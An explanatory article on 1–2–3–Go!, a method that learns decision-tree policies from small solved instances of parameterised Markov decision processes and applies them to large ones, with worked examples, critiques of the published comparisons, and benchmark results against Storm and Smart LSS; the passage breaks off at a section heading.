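# 1–2–3–Go!: policies for large Markov decision processes learned from small solved ones (Azeem, Křetínský and colleagues)

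## The problem: Markov decision processes too large to solve

1–2–3–Go! is a method for finding good decision rules in probabilistic models that are too large to analyse exactly. It solves a few small versions of a model exactly (the "1–2–3" in the name) and learns a single decision tree from the optimal choices. The tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action, and it serves as the decision rule for versions of any size. Muqsit Azeem, Debraj Chakraborty, Sudeep Kanav, Jan Křetínský, Mohammadsadegh Mohagheghi, Stefanie Mohr and Maximilian Weininger published the method in October 2024 as *1–2–3–Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* and presented it in Denver in January 2025 at VMCAI, a conference on formal verification.

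### Choice, chance and value

Markov decision processes (MDPs) describe systems in which some steps are chosen and others are left to chance. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, explain them with a children's board game. In each round a player throws a die. If it shows a fruit, the player picks one of that kind from its tree. If it shows the raven, the raven moves a step closer to the orchard, and if it shows the basket, the player may pick any fruit still hanging. The players win if they have all the fruit before the raven arrives. A state of this MDP consists of the fruit left on each tree, the position of the raven and the current result of the die. The throw is random, and the player has a real choice only when the die shows the basket.

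A policy is a rule that fixes which action to take in each state, for instance "always pick from the fullest tree". Under a given policy, only chance remains, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain. The value of the policy is the probability of reaching a goal state, here a win, in that chain.

Azeem and colleagues write an MDP as a tuple (S, A, δ, s̄, G). S is a finite set of states and A a finite set of actions. The function δ gives, for each state and each action available there, the probability of every possible next state. The process starts in s̄, and G is the set of goal states. The optimal value is then

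V = opt over all policies σ of P^σ(the process reaches G from s̄),

where opt stands for either the maximum or the minimum. Policies could in principle remember the past or throw dice of their own, but for this kind of question neither helps. Some policy that looks only at the current state, and picks one definite action there, already attains the optimum.

Whether to maximise or minimise depends on what the choices represent. In the board game, the players choose and want to win, so the maximum matters. In a model of a network protocol, the choices often stand for things nobody controls, such as the order in which machines act, and the minimum then gives what the protocol achieves in the worst case. Both occur in the benchmark model csma, in which several stations share one channel and a station whose message collides with another waits for a random time (a backoff) before trying again.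 The list of benchmark properties that accompanies PRISM, a widely used modelling language and model checker, includes for csma the maximum probability that all stations send successfully before a collision at maximum backoff, and the minimum probability that some station eventually delivers with fewer than K backoffs.

### Why exact solvers give out

A model checker is a program that computes such values. The one that matters here is Storm, which is open source and about ten years old. As Volk and colleagues describe the usual workflow, the program first expands a short, readable description of the system into the explicit model, with every state and every transition probability. It then solves a system of equations with one unknown per state. For a maximal probability, V(s) = 1 if s is a goal state, and otherwise

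V(s) = max over actions a of Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · V(s′),

with the sum running over all possible next states s′. The first step uses up memory and the second uses up time, and both depend on how many states there are.

The board game is small enough to solve easily. With two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and a raven two steps away, it has 90 states, and the full game has about 22,500. Models of several machines running side by side grow much faster, because each machine's condition combines with the conditions of all the others. If one machine can be in c conditions, n machines can be in up to c^n combinations of conditions. This growth is called the state-space explosion. In logs of PRISM runs hosted by Saarland University, csma with K = 2 has 36,850 states for three stations and 761,962 for four, about 21 times as many.

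Azeem and colleagues gave Storm an hour of processor time and 8 GB of memory per model. On the all-stations property of csma, it solved the model with five stations but failed with six. On the dining philosophers, where neighbours at a table share forks and each needs two to eat, it solved the model with 21 philosophers but failed with 34. Better hardware raises these limits only a little. Each added station makes the csma model about twenty times larger, so a machine with twenty times the memory can handle roughly one more station.

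Researchers have tried storing the model in a compressed symbolic form, exploiting its symmetries, and replacing it with a coarser abstraction. Azeem and colleagues point out that all of these are harder to apply efficiently to probabilistic systems than to non-probabilistic ones. Moving data to disk or spreading the work over many processors helps, but only by a limited factor.

Other methods look for a decent policy rather than an optimal one. This is often enough, as when an engineer wants a controller that works well or a tester wants a run that exposes a fault. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error, and it struggles when the only reward is for reaching the goal at the end. Lightweight statistical model checking draws policies at random, simulates them and keeps the best, which works badly when good policies are rare. Mohagheghi (2026), in *Upper Bound of Policies for Statistical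 Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, still calls state explosion "a fundamental challenge".

### One description, many instances

1–2–3–Go! starts from the observation that the human-written model descriptions in the standard benchmark collections are mostly short. The models become huge because a description contains a parameter, such as the number of participants in a protocol, that someone sets to a large value.

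Formally, a parameterised MDP consists of a set Θ of possible parameter settings and, for every setting θ in Θ, an MDP (S_θ, A_θ, δ_θ, s̄_θ, G_θ), called an instance. The definition allows instances that have nothing in common, but the method needs them to be similar. In practice they are, because all instances come from the same model description, usually written in PRISM, and every state is a tuple (v₁, …, vₙ) of values of named variables. A rule stated in terms of those variables therefore makes sense in more than one instance, which would not be true if the states were only numbered.

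Some parameters change the length of that tuple because they set the number of modules. A module is one component of a PRISM description, such as a station or a philosopher, and has its own state variables. A fourth station therefore adds states and also makes every state description longer. In the Saarland logs, PRISM needs 42 bits to encode a state with three stations and 54 with four.

Other parameters don't change the list of variables. In csma, K changes the range of existing variables. In a model of the game Pac-Man, MAX_STEPS sets the number of steps for which Pac-Man must avoid the ghosts. In a model of the Mars Exploration Rovers, a parameter x changes only the probabilities of some transitions, and the states are the same for every x.

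Wider ranges, as well as additional modules, can cause the explosion. Azeem and colleagues write that widening a range increases the number of states linearly, but the growth can be much faster. With three stations, raising K from 2 to 4 increases csma from 36,850 states to 1,460,287, a factor of about 40, which is a larger increase than adding a fourth station causes. The effects of the two kinds of parameter also compound. At K = 4, csma has only 7,958 states with two stations, and adding a third multiplies that number by more than 180.

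### The running example

To show how the method works, Azeem and colleagues use a toy model with one parameter, k. It has k + 1 blocks, numbered from 0 to k. Every state is a pair (m, x), where m is the block and x is the position inside it. Block 0 has three states: the initial state (0, 0), the goal (0, 2), and a sink (0, 1) with no path to the goal. Each of the other k blocks has two states, with x = 0 and x = 1, so the model has 2k + 3 states in total.

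There are two actions, a and b. From the initial state, a leads into block 1. At (m, 0), a moves to (m, 1) and b stays in place. At (m, 1), a returns to (m, 0) and b leaves the block, leading to the sink or to (m + 1, 0) with probability 1/2 each. In the last block, b instead leads from (k, 1) to the goal with certainty.

The best policy is to take a wherever x = 0 and b wherever x = 1. The process then passes through each block once and has to survive k − 1 coin tosses. Working backwards from the goal through the equations gives the same answer. In the last block V(k, 0) = V(k, 1) = 1, and in every earlier block

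V(m, 0) = V(m, 1) = 0.5 · V(m + 1, 0),

so the optimal value from the initial state is 0.5^(k−1). With k = 1 the model has 5 states and reaches the goal with probability 1. With k = 11 it has 25 states, and the optimal value is 0.5^10 = 1/1024, a little under 0.001.

Mistakes are expensive here. A policy that always takes b at some (m, 0) stays there forever, and one that always takes a at some (m, 1) before the last block shuttles back and forth without end. Either way the goal is out of reach. For k = 11, somebody who draws a policy by flipping one coin per state has less than one chance in two million of avoiding every such trap. (Flipping a fresh coin at each visit is another matter. The process then gets out of every block in the end and loses nothing but time, so the toy is not hard in every sense.)

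The parameter k belongs to the second group above because it widens the range of m without adding a variable, although Azeem, Křetínský and colleagues in one place call it the number of modules. The state space grows only linearly in k, so they have to imagine a value like k = 10^15 to make it too big to store.

### Values change, decisions often do not

Between k = 1 and k = 11, the optimal value drops by a factor of 1,024, but the optimal decisions stay the same. Optimal behaviour is often similar across instances, even when their values differ so much that a value computed for a small model is almost no guide to a large one. Azeem and colleagues therefore carry over the decisions instead of the values.

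1–2–3–Go! gives the example of a faulty protocol for mutual exclusion, which is meant to keep any two participants from using the same resource at once. Here a goal state is a violation, and a policy schedules the participants so that one occurs. The fault may be hard to find with many participants, but with only two, a program can search every possibility and find a sequence of steps that breaks the protocol. The same sequence may then work with many participants, because what the others do may be irrelevant.

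The "may" in that argument is needed because a fault that takes three participants to trigger will not show up with two, however thorough the search, and nothing guarantees in advance that a given model behaves like the toy example. The first author, Azeem (2025), writes in *Scalable Solutions for Decision-Making Systems Using Explainable Policy Representations*, a summary of a doctoral project, that the first experiments are promising but that more research is needed on how well the method generalises across diverse benchmarks.

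### An earlier attempt

Before 1–2–3–Go!, Rataj and Woźna-Szcześniak had already proposed a way to act in large models by solving small ones, in the workshop paper *Extrapolation of an Optimal Policy using Statistical Probabilistic Model Checking* (2016) and a later journal article (2018). They too use a model checker to find the optimal choices in several small MDPs. From these they form a hypothesis about a decision boundary for the large model, an analytic expression that separates the states where one action is right from the states where another is. They then test statistically on the large model whether the boundary is locally optimal and whether the policy it represents is "good enough", and the result strengthens or weakens the hypothesis. Their scope is wider in that they also treat games with several players and allow any property in a logic with a probability operator for which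 a model-checking method exists, whereas Azeem and colleagues keep to reachability.

Azeem and colleagues cite the 2018 article in a single sentence, alongside work on neural networks, as a way to settle the choices in large MDPs. They do not discuss how close it is to their own idea. They claim that their use of decision trees is new because, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had used trees to compute or generalise policies for arbitrarily large systems. Others had used trees to store existing policies, and Pyeatt and Howe had used them in 1999 to approximate values in reinforcement learning, but only for the one model at hand.

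As a claim about trees, this is compatible with the earlier work. The paper's closing remark is harder to reconcile with it. 1–2–3–Go! describes its method as a first, generic attempt to exploit the regularity across instances, "opening the new paradigm", but Rataj and Woźna-Szcześniak had exploited the same regularity eight years before. The remark is therefore right only if the emphasis is on "generic". That reading has some merit, because an analytic boundary is a hypothesis that someone has to form for the model in question, while a tree learner picks its own tests on the state variables from whatever optimal choices it receives.

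## How to build the policy from small instances

The tree learner's only training data are the optimal choices from small instances, so the first decision is which instances to solve.

### Choosing the base instances

Any instance a model checker can solve can serve as a base instance, but Azeem and colleagues warn that a very small one may contain too little information for a good tree. They advise using knowledge of the model to choose the instances, if it is available. Otherwise, the user can set a time budget and solve as many instances as it allows.

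For their own experiments they searched. They learned trees from different sets of base instances, raising the parameters linearly in some sets and exponentially in others, and tried each tree on models larger than those it came from. One or two instances were often enough. These are the sets they settled on:

| Model | Base instances |
|---|---|
| Dining philosophers | N = 4 |
| pnueli-zuck (processes competing for a shared resource) | N = 3 |
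| csma | N = 2 and N = 3, both with K = 2 |
| consensus (processes that have to agree on a value) | N = 2 and N = 3, both with K = 8 |
| zeroconf_dl (a device choosing a network address) | N = 1000, K = 2, deadline = 50 |
| firewire (connected devices electing a leader) | deadline = 200, delay = 3 |
| Mars Exploration Rovers | n = 1, x = 0.01 |
| Pac-Man | MAX_STEPS = 5 |

No set of small instances has more than two members, despite the "1–2–3" in the name, and where there are two, they differ only in the number of modules. The instances do not have to be the smallest possible. For zeroconf_dl, Azeem and colleagues deliberately chose a larger one with non-trivial values for all three parameters, which let them use the same instance whichever parameter they scaled up.

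If somebody picks a base set because its tree does well on certain larger instances, the score on those instances will overstate how well the tree does on others. It is safer to keep a few solvable instances out of the search to test the chosen tree on.

### A comparison that does not add up

Azeem and colleagues report one such comparison in detail, for the all-stations property of csma. They learned a tree from each of four base sets and give its value on the instance with N = 2 and K = 2. The tree from (N = 2, K = 2) alone scores 0.9159. Adding the instance with K = 4, or those with K = 4 and K = 6, leaves the score unchanged to ten decimal places. Adding (N = 3, K = 2) raises it to 0.9193, and they kept this set.

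If the labels are correct, that improvement is impossible. The first tree comes from an optimal policy for the same instance used to evaluate it, and the learner keeps splitting until the tree reproduces that policy. The first tree should therefore already reach the maximum.

The published scores also conflict with the benchmark's reference values. In the logs hosted by Saarland University, PRISM computes a maximum of 0.875 for this instance, so both scores are too high. The reference minimum is also 0.875, so every policy scores exactly that. The scores don't match the neighbouring instances either. For N = 3 and K = 2, the reference maximum is about 0.8596, again below both scores. For N = 2 and K = 4, it is 1023/1024, and the trees that had this instance in their base set should have come close to that. Either the label is wrong or the model differs from the standard one, so the comparison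 is not evidence for the chosen base set.

The reference values can still help to check whether an instance is worth learning from. Where the minimum and maximum coincide, every policy is optimal, so there is nothing to learn from the one the solver returns. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case for N = 2 and K = 6, where the choice of action makes no difference in any of the 66,718 states. For this property, then, anything there is to learn probably comes from the instance with three stations. Azeem and colleagues removed combinations of model and property with equal minimum and maximum from their benchmark set. It would make sense to run the same test on each candidate base instance, since these take little compute to solve.

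### Solving the instances and collecting decisions

For each base instance b, Storm computes an optimal policy σ_b as a table with one action per state. Algorithm 1 in *1–2–3–Go!* merges these tables into one data set D. It adds the pair (s, σ_b(s)) to D for every state s of b that is not a goal state and that the process can reach from the initial state while following σ_b.

There is nothing left to decide in a goal state, and the table's entry for a state that the policy never enters has no effect. Leaving these states out speeds up learning and limits the tree to decisions that the policy has to make.

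The reduction can be large. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) cleans its policies in much the same way, and also drops states with only one available action. This leaves 2,395 decisions in a pnueli-zuck model with about 308,000 states, and 673 in a Pac-Man model with 853,000 states.

For the running example with its blocks, the simplest instance, k = 1, is enough. The goal (0, 2) drops out, and so does the sink (0, 1), because with a single block the process never gets there. What remains is

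(0, 0) → a, (1, 0) → a, (1, 1) → b.

The filter does not always remove sinks. With k = 2, the optimal policy ends up in the sink half the time, so the sink enters the data with whatever action the solver lists for it. If that action is a, the tree needs an additional test to reproduce a choice that has no effect. A larger base instance can therefore make the tree more complicated without improving it.

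The same thing happens wherever several actions are equally good, because the solver has to pick one of them. In Volk and colleagues' board game, the tree for Storm's policy had 15 layers, partly because Storm's arbitrary choices followed no pattern that a small tree could express.

One remedy is to collect all the optimal actions of a state instead of one, which the data format of Algorithm 1 allows. The learner can then choose whichever gives the simpler tree. But the value of the next state isn't enough to decide which actions are optimal. In the running example, V(m, 0) = V(m, 1) in every block, so staying at (m, 0) and going back from (m, 1) to (m, 0) both lead to a state with the best possible value. Judged by that value alone, both actions would count as optimal in every state of the blocks, and the data would no longer show which action makes progress.

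Kinská and colleagues describe this trap and avoid it by keeping an action only if it has the optimal value and a positive probability of bringing the process closer to the goal. This correctly leaves only a at (1, 0) and only b at (1, 1). When the aim is to *avoid* the goal states, revisiting the same states does no harm, so any action with the optimal value is safe.

### Giving actions stable names

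Model checkers usually number the actions, so the obvious label for a decision is the number of the chosen action, but this works only when all instances have the same modules. Azeem and colleagues use the dining philosophers to show how it fails otherwise.

With three philosophers, the initial state has six actions. Numbers 0, 1 and 2 mean that the first, second and third philosopher thinks, and numbers 3, 4 and 5 mean that they eat, in the same order. When a fourth philosopher joins, number 3 means that the fourth philosopher thinks, and the first philosopher's eating moves to number 4. A tree learned from the three-philosopher instance with "3" in a leaf would therefore make the fourth philosopher think when the first should eat.

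The solution is to use names. A command in a PRISM model has the form

[label] guard -> prob_1 : update_1 + … + prob_n : update_n,

where the guard is the condition under which the command may run, and the label is normally optional. Before solving anything, Azeem and colleagues give every unlabelled command a label such as phil_0_line_7, which stands for the command on line 7 of the first philosopher's module. The label means the same thing however many philosophers there are.

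Each new label must be unique, because PRISM also uses labels for synchronisation. If commands in two modules share a label, the modules must execute them at the same time. Labelling every philosopher's eating action "eat" would therefore produce a different MDP. Commands that are meant to synchronise already share a label, which stays unchanged.

Stable names do not help with modules that the base instances lack. A tree learned from an instance with four philosophers tests only their variables and has only their labels in its leaves. Whether that is enough for a larger instance depends on the property.

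### Learning the tree

Finding the smallest decision tree for a data set is NP-complete, so practical learners build the tree greedily from the top. At each node, they choose the test that best separates the actions. Azeem and colleagues allow only tests of the form "v > c", where v is one state variable and c is a constant.

To compare tests, they use the Gini impurity,

G = 1 − Σ p_a²,

where p_a is the share of the data at the node that has action a. It is 0 if all the data agree on one action, and 1/2 if two actions are equally common. The score of a test is the average impurity of the two groups it produces, weighted by their size, and the learner takes the test with the lowest score. It then treats each group in the same way, and stops when a group contains only one action or no test can divide it further.

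In the running example, two of the three pairs have action a and one has b, so the impurity at the start is

1 − (2/3)² − (1/3)² = 4/9.

The test x > 0 separates (0, 0) and (1, 0), both with action a, from (1, 1), which has action b. Both groups are pure, so the score is 0. The test m > 0 separates (0, 0) from (1, 0) and (1, 1). The second group contains one a and one b, so its impurity is 1/2 and the score is 1/3 · 0 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3. The learner picks x > 0 and stops. The resulting tree has two leaves, b for x > 0 and a otherwise.

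This is the optimal policy for every k. The tree generalizes because it does not contain m, the variable whose range grows with k. No learner could have determined from the data alone that the tree would generalize. If a test on m had separated the three pairs just as well, the choice between the two tests would have been arbitrary.

A decision tree that does test a growing variable still gives an action for every state, since any value beyond those in the base instances falls on the same side of each test as the largest value in them. That action may be wrong, as it can be in the board game. Volk and colleagues found a small decision tree for the game only after adding tests that compare the fruit trees, so that the policy can pick from the fullest. Tests on single variables can imitate such a comparison for small numbers by going through the cases. But a decision tree learned from an instance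 with at most two pieces of each fruit treats "four apples, three pears" and "three apples, four pears" alike, because both count as "more than one of each". Kinská and colleagues extract additional tests automatically from the guards in the PRISM model, which *1–2–3–Go!* does not do.

With several base instances, the same state can occur with different actions. No test can separate two identical states, so they end up in the same leaf of the decision tree, and the leaf gets the action that occurs most often. Azeem and colleagues see this majority vote as a way to filter out actions that appear in only a few unrepresentative instances. This requires at least three instances, because with two, and one action per state from each, every disagreement is a tie. None of the sets of base instances in their experiments has more than two. They don't explain how the learner handles the variables of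 a third station in data from an instance with only two stations, so anyone who reimplements the method will have to decide this.

### Using the tree

Looking up an action in the tree requires only the current state, not a list of the other states or a solution of the large model. The computation needed to build the policy therefore does not depend on the size of the instance where it will be used.

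If the leaf contains an action that is not available in the current state, the implementation chooses uniformly at random among the available actions. Azeem and colleagues report that this never happened in their experiments.

### Exact trees or smaller ones

Azeem and colleagues let the tree fit the data exactly, which they call overfitting. This suits the problem because an exact solver produces the data, without the noise that makes overfitting a mistake in most of machine learning, and because a single wrong decision can ruin a policy. In the running example, if the learner had stopped at the root and taken the majority action, a, the tree would match two thirds of the data but never reach the goal.

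However, an exact tree has to reproduce the solver's arbitrary choices along with the important ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues found optimal policies that fit into a tree of depth 2 where the policy from Storm did not fit into one of depth 5. Much of an exact tree may therefore reflect arbitrary choices made on one small instance, and there is little reason to expect these to carry over to larger ones.

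Kinská and colleagues built dtControl 2+ε, a tool that makes such trees smaller. Given an MDP and a tolerance ε, it returns a tree whose value is within ε of the optimum. It removes states where the choice hardly matters, such as those where the best and worst policies reach the goal with almost the same probability. It also stops splitting early and prunes branches, then uses Storm to check the finished tree. If the loss in value is too large, the tool tries again with less aggressive simplifications.

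Of 38 benchmarks, 15 had trees with at most 15 nodes at ε = 0, and 30 did at ε = 0.01. In 18 cases, a single leaf was enough at ε = 0.01, giving a policy that takes one particular action when it is available and otherwise chooses at random. Random choice is a regular part of these policies, whereas *1–2–3–Go!* uses it only as a fallback.

Algorithm 1 already provides some of these gains. On the pnueli-zuck model, which has about 308,000 states, the older tool dtControl 2 produced a tree with 171,373 nodes when it had to represent a decision for every state, while dtControl 2+ε produced a tree with one node. After Andriushchenko and colleagues removed the irrelevant states by hand, dtControl's tree had 1,258 inner nodes, or roughly 2,500 nodes in total. This simple filter accounts for most of the reduction, though a tree of that size is still far from readable.

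Andriushchenko and colleagues' tool, dtPaynt, searches for the best tree up to a given depth instead of starting from a fixed policy. It first computes the best policy in a relaxed version of the problem and uses a constraint solver to check whether a tree of that depth can represent it. If not, it divides the set of candidate trees and continues with the parts, discarding any part that cannot contain a better tree than the best found so far. In a small maze, the optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average and requires a tree of depth 4, while the best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps.

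This search is slow for deep trees, but it can also shrink an existing tree piece by piece. For a csma model with 1.5 million states, it cut a tree from 236 inner nodes to 22 in half an hour, with less than 1% loss in performance. *Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs* (Andriushchenko, Ceska and colleagues, 2025) developed this combination of learning and local search further. Chakraborty and Křetínský co-wrote both that paper and *1–2–3–Go!*.

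All three works look for a small tree for one given MDP. Kinská and colleagues mention that a user can apply the resulting tree to other versions of the model, "in the spirit of" *1–2–3–Go!*, but their experiments concern tree size, the effect of ε, the contribution of each shortcut and running time. In their work on deductive synthesis, Andriushchenko and colleagues include large instances of standard models but compute a new tree for each. Neither tests whether a small tree generalizes better to other instances than an exact one.

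Simplifying the policy could make it work better or worse on larger instances. A simple rule depends less on the details of the instance it comes from, but the tolerance ε holds only for that instance, and a situation too rare to matter there may be common in a larger one. For csma with two stations and the aim of finishing quickly, dtControl 2+ε needs five nodes at ε = 0.000001 and three at ε = 0.01. The smaller tree omits the branch that deals with collisions, and that branch would be useful with ten stations.

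Small losses can also multiply. If a model consists of blocks that the process must pass through one after another, a shortcut that loses 1% of the chance of success per block seems harmless with one block, but with a hundred blocks it leaves only 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the optimal value.

Kinská and colleagues measure ε as an absolute difference in probability, which causes a further problem when the optimal value is small. In the running example, the optimal value at k = 8 is 0.5^7, or about 0.008, so every policy is within ε = 0.01 of the optimum, even one that never reaches the goal. The pruning step then returns a trivial tree. Pruning a tree before carrying it over therefore requires base instances with optimal values well above ε.

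*Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) comes closer to what the method needs. It describes a search for one decision tree that works in every MDP of a given set. The search solved 53 benchmarks that a more direct encoding of the problem could not. If the base instances could serve as that set, a joint search might replace the majority vote and settle disagreements by their effect on the value. The resulting tree would have a guarantee for each base instance, but not for larger instances.

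## How to measure the policy on a large instance, and what that proves

The decision tree is learned from small instances, so its performance on a large one still has to be measured. This is easier than finding an optimal policy, because the tree already determines which action to take in each state.

### Computing the value exactly

A program can build the induced Markov chain outwards from the initial state. It looks up the tree's action there, adds the states to which that action can lead, and continues with each of those. It never has to build states that only other actions reach. The equations for the value then lose their maximum and become linear:

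V^σ(s) = Σ δ(s, σ(s))(s′) · V^σ(s′),

where σ is the tree's policy. V^σ is 1 in goal states and 0 in states from which σ can no longer reach the goal.

This can save a lot of computation. Storm could not solve the model with 34 dining philosophers, but Azeem and colleagues computed the tree's value on it in about two seconds. But the saving depends on how much of the MDP the tree's policy visits. In the running example, the best policy can reach every state when k is above 1, so the chain has as many states as the MDP.

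### Estimating the value by simulation

If the chain is too large as well, statistical model checking can estimate the value. Each run starts in the initial state, then repeatedly takes the tree's action and draws the next state according to the model's probabilities, until it reaches the goal or can no longer reach it. The estimate is the share of runs that reach the goal. The program needs to store only the current state during a run.

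Hoeffding's inequality tells us how many runs are enough. For the estimate to lie within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices to take

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. An error of 0.01 at 99% confidence requires 26,492 runs. Halving the error quadruples this number, while raising the confidence to 99.9% adds only 43%. The size of the model does not appear in the formula, although a larger model may need longer runs.

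Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, advise against this formula because it requires more runs than necessary. They recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, it needs at most 9,701 runs instead of 18,445.

The difference between the Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson intervals matters most for small values. In the running example with k = 11, the tree's value is 1/1024, so about 26 of 26,492 runs reach the goal. Hoeffding's interval then extends from 0 to about 0.011, which gives no useful lower bound. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the same runs extends from roughly 0.0006 to 0.0016.

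Whichever interval one uses, simulating until it looks narrow enough produces more wrong results than the stated confidence allows. Picking the best of several trees by their estimates requires more runs. For ten trees, at the same error and confidence as before, a formula in *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues, 2014) gives about 38,000 runs per tree.

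A run may also never end, for instance if the tree sends the process back and forth between two states. To detect such loops in general, the simulator would have to store the states it has visited, which simulation is meant to avoid. It can instead stop every run at some maximum length. Unfinished runs can safely be counted as failures when the aim is to maximise, since this can only lower the estimate, but they have to count as successes when the aim is to minimise.

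### A bound from one side

No policy can beat the optimum, so the tree's value is a lower bound on the optimal value when maximising and an upper bound when minimising. If the value is estimated by simulation, the lower bound is the estimate minus ε and the upper bound is the estimate plus ε, and the bound holds with the chosen confidence.

The distance to the optimum usually remains unknown. If a tree reaches the goal with probability 0.20, the maximum could be anything from 0.20 to 1. But a tree with value 1 is optimal when maximising, because no probability is higher, and so is a tree with value 0 when minimising.

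Azeem and colleagues call their policies "provably good enough", which only makes sense relative to a stated requirement. Suppose an engineer needs a controller that succeeds with probability at least 0.95. If the tree's exact value is 0.97, it meets the requirement, even if another policy would reach 0.99. An estimate of 0.97 with an error of 0.01 is also sufficient, at the chosen confidence, but an estimate of 0.955 with the same error is not, because the true value could be below 0.95. If the tree falls short, a better policy may still meet the requirement.

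In verification, the claim is often about all policies. For csma, it might be that some station delivers with fewer than K backoffs with probability at least 0.3, whatever order the stations act in. One policy with a lower probability refutes this. For five stations and K = 2, the tree's value is 0.21, so the claim is false. A value of 0.35 would not have proved the claim, since another policy could still have a probability below 0.3.

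Proving such a claim takes a bound from the other side. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, show what this involves. For an upper bound on the maximal probability, one assigns a number x(s) between 0 and 1 to every state, with 1 for goal states, such that

x(s) ≥ Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · x(s′)

for every available action a. No policy can then reach the goal from s with a probability above x(s). Each check is simple, but there is one for every action in every state, so state explosion is a problem here too. For the same reason, the tool dtControl 2+ε by Kinská and colleagues can guarantee that a tree is close to the optimum only where Storm is able to compute the optimum.

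A regular model may allow a formula in place of a table. In the running example, let x be 0.5^(k−m) in block m, for m from 1 to k, 0.5^(k−1) in the initial state, 0 in the sink and 1 in the goal. The inequality holds for every action, so no policy does better than 0.5^(k−1), which the tree achieves. This proves that the tree is optimal for every k, which measuring individual instances could not do.

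Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, automate proofs that cover a whole range of parameters. Their algorithms handle models with polynomial arithmetic, and their test cases are continuous random walks, which are very different from protocols with a growing number of modules. Without such a proof, a measured value holds only for the instance measured.

### What the tree had to compete with

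Azeem and colleagues tested 21 combinations of a model, a property and one parameter, which they increased while keeping any others fixed. Where they could, they included an instance that Storm solved within a minute, one that it solved within an hour and one that it could not solve within an hour and 8 GB of memory. They used the time of Storm's fastest engine. They evaluated the trees exactly on all instances except four of the csma model, where they used simulation.

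1–2–3–Go! compares its policies with three kinds that need no solved instances, all run in the simulator MODES. One is the uniform policy, which chooses at random among the available actions each time it enters a state. Another is a set of 1,000 random policies that each stick to one action per state, with 1,000 runs for each policy. The best score among so many policies probably makes that policy look better than it is. For zeroconf_dl with K = 2, the minimum and maximum values any policy can achieve are both about 0.34, yet the best of the 1,000 scored 0.39.

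The strongest competitor is smart lightweight scheduler sampling (Smart LSS), which D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues developed. *Digging for Decision Trees* (Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns, 2024) explains how it works in MODES. A table with an action for every state would take too much memory, so a 32-bit integer represents the whole policy. In each state, MODES hashes this integer with the state's variables and uses the result to select the action, so the same integer always leads to the same action in the same state.

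The search begins with many random integers and simulates the policy that each one defines a few times. It then discards the worse half, doubles the number of runs for the rest, and repeats until one policy is left. A final simulation estimates that policy's value. As with the tree, the result bounds the optimum from one side only, and its confidence interval doesn't show how far the policy's value is from the optimum.

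Smart LSS does well if good policies are common. On a model with about 5 × 10^16 states, D'Argenio and colleagues estimated two minimal probabilities as 0.496 and 0.745. The true values, which they inferred from smaller instances, were 0.5 and 0.75.

If many decisions all have to be right, random sampling is unlikely to find a good policy. Mohagheghi gives the example of an MDP with 48 two-way decisions, in which every mistake halves the probability of reaching the goal. Only 49 of the 2^48 policies make at most one mistake. To have a 90% chance of drawing one of them, a program would have to try about 1.3 × 10^13 policies, but there are only about 4.3 × 10^9 32-bit integers.

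Mohagheghi also estimated how many random policies various benchmark models would require, and most of the estimates exceed 10^30. They are doubtful because they extrapolate from at most 500 sampled policies and assume that a normal distribution holds far into the tail. The measured errors are better evidence. Smart sampling in another tool, Plasma Lab, gave errors of 0.45 and 0.52 on two instances of firewire, but less than 0.05 on the Mars Exploration Rovers (mer) and zero on zeroconf.

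### The thirteen successes

Azeem and colleagues report near-optimal values for 13 of the 21 combinations. In two of the other eight, where the tree carries over less well, it still beats Smart LSS. These are some of the results for the 13:

| Model and aim | Instance | Optimum (Storm) | Tree | Smart LSS | Uniform | Random (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| firewire, minimise | delay = 21 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
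| firewire, minimise | delay = 34 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| firewire, minimise | deadline = 500 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| csma+some_before, minimise | N = 5 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| csma+some_before, minimise | N = 8 | 0.04 | 0.03 (simulated) | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| csma+some_before, minimise | N = 13 | unsolved | not evaluated | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| philosophers, maximise | N = 21 | 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.00 |
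| philosophers, maximise | N = 34 | unsolved | 1 | 0.49 | 1 | 0 |
| zeroconf_dl, maximise | N = 32000 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| zeroconf_dl, maximise | deadline = 3200 | unsolved | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| mer, maximise | n = 1000 | 0.20 | 0.20 | no result | no result | 0.00 |
| mer, maximise | n = 55000 | unsolved | 0.20 | no result | no result | 0.00 |

The most impressive results are for firewire. With a delay of 34, the optimal policy always avoids the goal states, and so does the tree learned from an instance with a delay of 3. All the random methods reach those states almost every time. On csma with five stations, the tree matches the optimum, while Smart LSS's value is almost twice as high as the optimum. With eight stations, the simulation error of 0.05 at 95% confidence makes the tree appear to beat the optimum.

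Some of the 13 are less informative than this. Four of them increase K in zeroconf_dl or csma, and on those every method that returns a result gets about the same value. Five of the 13 are variants of zeroconf_dl. In one of these, which minimises a probability with a deadline of 200, the optimum is about 5 × 10^−207 and the tree's value is about 3 × 10^−43. The tree is near-optimal in absolute terms, but its probability is more than 10^163 times the optimum.

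### Beyond the reach of Storm

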